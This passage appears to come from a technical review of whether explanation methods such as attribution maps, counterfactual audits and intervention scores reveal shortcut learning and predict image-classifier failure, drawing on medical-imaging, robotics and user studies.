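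In the task of detecting enlarged hearts, 90% of the sick patients in training came from one X-ray collection and 10% from another, and the test set reversed these proportions. The pneumonia task used the same design, but with the two directions from which a chest X-ray can be taken instead of two collections. Overlap in the table is the intersection over union between the highest-scoring pixels of an Integrated Gradients map and the marked region.

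| Training | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pixels outside the region shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

GradMask penalises gradients outside the region. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal responses to an X-ray and to a copy with the pixels outside the region shuffled. On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUROC from far below chance to 0.68, but the attribution maps overlapped the region even less than before.

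In a synthetic task, however, networks with better maps also generalised better. The networks had to count crosses, but a small box in one corner revealed the answer. This shortcut occupied a separate part of the image, so a map could either highlight it or leave it out. But the hospital or viewing direction can alter an X-ray everywhere, including inside the marked region, so a map that stays within that region doesn't guarantee that the classifier will generalise.

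Viviano and colleagues caution that their samples were small and their shifts large. Overlap with the region a doctor outlined also measures a map's plausibility more than its faithfulness, so the result is mainly a warning against trusting a classifier because its maps look medically sensible. Li and colleagues later did improve accuracy on camera-trap pictures from new locations by training on maps, but they trained the maps to agree across locations instead of to match an outline.

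### Shortcuts that nobody has told you about

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a classifier for knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They ask whether explanations could reveal the fault to her.

To find out, researchers planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as a shortcut in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs. They then added each shortcut to pictures that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to the class paired with that shortcut in training. They counted a classifier as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class. They judged the explanations against these labels, which came from comparing predictions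 on the same pictures with and without the shortcut.

They compared the explanations of faulty and normal classifiers in three situations:

- The picture contains the shortcut, and the user knows about it. Attribution maps could confirm reliance on the visible tag and stripes, but were less effective for the blur.
- The picture contains the shortcut, but the classifier is normal. Attribution maps were prone to false alarms, as in the watermark study four years later.
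- The picture doesn't contain the shortcut, because the user doesn't know to look for one. No method could reliably distinguish the faulty classifier from the normal one.

The third result is partly unavoidable, because even a faithful explanation cannot mark a tag in a picture that has none. Minimal sufficient pixel sets have the same limitation, so a user needs to examine many pictures, including some that contain the shortcut.

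*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests in its subtitle that some of these explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts. Like the study it responds to, it compares explanations of classifiers with and without a shortcut. The two positions may be compatible. In the watermark study, the difference between confounded and balanced networks was tiny but statistically very clear over thousands of maps. Someone with a single classifier and no clean copy for comparison can't use such a difference.

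An attribution map can't separate a shortcut from the object when both occupy the same pixels. In *Caption-Driven Explainability*, Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on handwritten fives, all red, and eights, all green, so a map could mark the digit but not show whether its colour or its shape mattered. They transplanted part of the classifier into CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and checked whether the combined model responded more to descriptions of colour or of shape. It responded more to colour, and more to shape after they had retrained the classifier on grey digits. They claim an advantage over attribution maps but report no side-by-side test. In this case, they could also have easily recoloured the digits and checked whether the predictions changed.

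### Audits of skin-cancer classifiers

Interventions have uncovered shortcuts in medical classifiers. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals and matched positive controls* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier cases. In one, surgical ink on the skin raised a certified network's melanoma scores and lowered its specificity (the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared) from 84.1% to 45.8%. In the other, DeGrave and colleagues audited five dermatology classifiers with generated counterfactual images, which dermatologists then interpreted. The classifiers used the pigmentation of the lesion, as doctors do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance may well change with a new camera, so a clinic could test how such a change affects the classifier before buying one.

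Such audits can also be wrong. Rahman and colleagues tested one, for which they built an image generator with seven adjustable properties from a checklist that dermatologists use, such as pigmentation and blood vessels. The audit raises one property from 0 to 1, keeps the settings for the other six fixed and records the change in the classifier's raw score. As controls, they trained classifiers that each detect a single property, so they knew which property the audit should identify.

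The first attempt failed under the rule set in advance, because the audit did not identify "blue-whitish veil" as the target of the classifier trained to detect it. The problem was with the control. Almost none of the pictures in the collection had a clear veil, so those labelled high and low for veil differed more in their blood vessels than in the veil itself. The classifier had probably learned something other than the veil, and the audit may have been right about it.

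The training pictures were then matched so that the two groups differed in little except the target. For the four properties that the generator controlled best, the audit now identified the target of all 16 controls. TCAV, a widely used alternative, identified 11. It finds a direction in the network's activations that separates pictures with a concept from random ones, and measures how sensitive the prediction is to that direction.

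A plain regression of the classifier's output on the measured properties of real pictures also identified all 16 without any intervention, so the matched controls can't show that intervening was necessary. The two methods may still perform differently on ordinary data, because matching had removed the correlations that normally mislead regressions.

Classifiers trained on randomly shuffled labels also produced statistically significant responses, so significance alone is not evidence that a melanoma classifier uses a property. The generator's controls also overlapped. Turning up pigmentation raised the measured veil by 7.2 standard deviations and the measured pigmentation by only 3.2. The melanoma score rose with this control in all 21 classifiers trained on two large collections, and after rescaling, the rise was about four times as large as with shuffled labels. Pigmentation may not be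 the only reason for that rise, since the control also changed the veil.

The controls test only whether the audit finds what a classifier uses. A network trained on one of the study's collections had an AUROC of 0.833 on that collection and 0.673 on another. Predicting such a drop would also require knowing how the properties the network relies on differ between the collections.

### Do larger pixel sets mean more errors?

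A simpler warning sign would be a number computed for each image, such as the size of its minimal sufficient pixel set. The ReX comparison *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* measured these sets for 15 classifiers on 500 labelled ImageNet photographs. For all 15, the average set was larger when the prediction was wrong. After adjusting for differences between classifiers, the gap was 2.6% of the image's area. In a smaller test on Caltech-256, it was 3.3%.

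The paper proposes an extra check after each classification, treating a prediction as suspect if its set is as large as those of earlier errors, but concedes that the effect is small. Suppose that set sizes for right and wrong predictions both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10% of the image (an invented figure). A randomly chosen error would then have a larger set than a randomly chosen correct prediction only 57% of the time. The cut-off would also have to differ between classifiers, since their average set sizes ranged from 5% to 25% of the image.

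Classifiers are often less confident when they are wrong, and explaining an uncertain prediction may take more pixels. If so, the check might add little to the confidence score, which needs no extra computation. The test images also resembled the training images, so the finding applies to individual errors, not to failure after a shift.

### A forecast for a robot arm

The closest thing to a successful forecast from interventions comes from robotics. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements for a simulated robot arm. The method would transfer easily to image classifiers.

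They blur random parts of the image and measure how much the chosen movement changes. A region's score is the average change over the masks that hide it, which makes the method a close relative of RISE. They then take the highest-scoring regions $H$ and compute the share that lies in the irrelevant part of the scene $B$, such as the wall:

$$\frac{|H \cap B|}{|H|}.$$

Across 41 tasks, each repeated with five random seeds, this share, a measure of how much the robot relied on the wall, had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate.

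This number probably overstates how well the method predicts failure. Zhang and colleagues tried five cut-offs for "highest-scoring" and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation. They also pooled 18 tasks from training with 23 new ones. If the robot relies less on the wall and succeeds more often in the training tasks, a correlation appears even if the share can't predict which new tasks will fail. A more convincing test would use only the new tasks and a cut-off chosen beforehand.

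The main experiments compared the scores with the network's attention weights on other measures, such as whether the map changes when the movement does. The correlation with success therefore doesn't establish that interventions predict success better than ordinary maps do. An equivalent test for the cow classifier would measure how much of the important area lies on the meadow and check whether that predicts accuracy on unseen farms.

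### Explaining the drop afterwards

Once accuracy has fallen, the question changes to which part of the shift was responsible. Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, describe a method by Budhathoki and colleagues that uses a causal graph of the data. The graph splits the distribution into *mechanisms*, each giving the probabilities of one variable $v_i$ once its direct causes $\mathrm{pa}_i$ are known:

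$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i).$$

The method replaces some of the old mechanisms with new ones and measures how far the distribution moves. A large move needn't harm a classifier, so for our purposes it is better to track accuracy through the same replacements. Take a classifier with these accuracies (all numbers are invented):

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 95% | 50% |
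| Camel | 60% | 95% |

On the old farm, half the animals are cows, 90% of the cows stand on grass, and 90% of the camels stand on sand. The classifier's overall accuracy is 91%. On the new farm, 80% of the animals are cows, and only 20% of each species stand on their usual ground. The classifier's accuracy falls to 60.6%.

Two mechanisms have changed, the mix of animals and the ground each species stands on. Replacing only the mix gives an accuracy of 90.7%, and replacing only the ground gives 63%. Each change's contribution depends on which comes first, so we can average over both orders, as Shapley values do. The ground then accounts for about 29 points of the drop and the mix for about 1. The farmer should look for training pictures of cows on sand and needn't worry about having more cows.

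Predicting failure this way requires a correct causal graph and labels for the new pictures. It also assumes that the four accuracies in the table stay the same. A fogged lens would lower them, because it changes a third mechanism, how a cow on grass turns into pixels.

The same calculation could have been used to predict the 60.6% before deployment. This would have required measuring the four accuracies, perhaps by pasting animals onto other backgrounds, and knowing where the animals on the new farm stand.

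Kulinski and Inouye's method needs no causal graph. It looks for a function $T$ that turns old data into data resembling the new. For simple data, $T$ might add the difference between the old and new averages. For images, $T$ is a neural network that translates a picture from the old style into the new, and a person compares each $x$ with its $T(x)$ to see what has changed. These pairs explain the shift but not the classifier's errors. Running the classifier on both pictures would connect the shift to the errors, provided that $T$ doesn't change what kind of object is pictured.

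### Do people find the faults?

Readers may miss a warning that an explanation contains. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Participants saw attribution maps from SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture), TCAV results, the most influential training pictures, or only the predictions. Half the groups knew that there might be a shortcut. None of the explanations helped participants detect a faulty classifier unless they knew this. Even then, only TCAV helped, and only when the shortcut was visible.

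In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave people with machine-learning experience two practical tasks. The first was to choose the better of two detectors of buses and trains, one of which had been trained on pictures of cars, vans and trucks mislabelled as buses and trains. The second was to predict whether blurring part of a picture, as a worn camera or bad weather might, would change a prediction. Some participants saw maps only while studying examples, and others saw them throughout. One kind of map was an "oracle" that the researchers had drawn to reveal the answers.

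| Explanation | Choosing a detector: correct | Predicting the effect of blur: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No other row differed significantly from the first after correction for multiple comparisons. The percentages suggest groups of only about six people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The oracle result is still discouraging, because real maps are unlikely to be as informative as the oracle's.

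Participants' comments suggest how maps can distract. In the blur task, blurring a picture without a bus or train did not change the prediction. Of the people who saw no maps, 83% mentioned this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. One person with Grad-CAM maps decided instead that the detector "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern".

Im and colleagues did not test shortcuts or a real shift at deployment. Zablocki and colleagues tested one shortcut, the driving classifier's left-lane bias, and 65% of people found it when they saw pictures edited to flip the prediction. This result is more encouraging, but the two studies of attribution maps tested different faults and did not show participants edited pictures of this kind.
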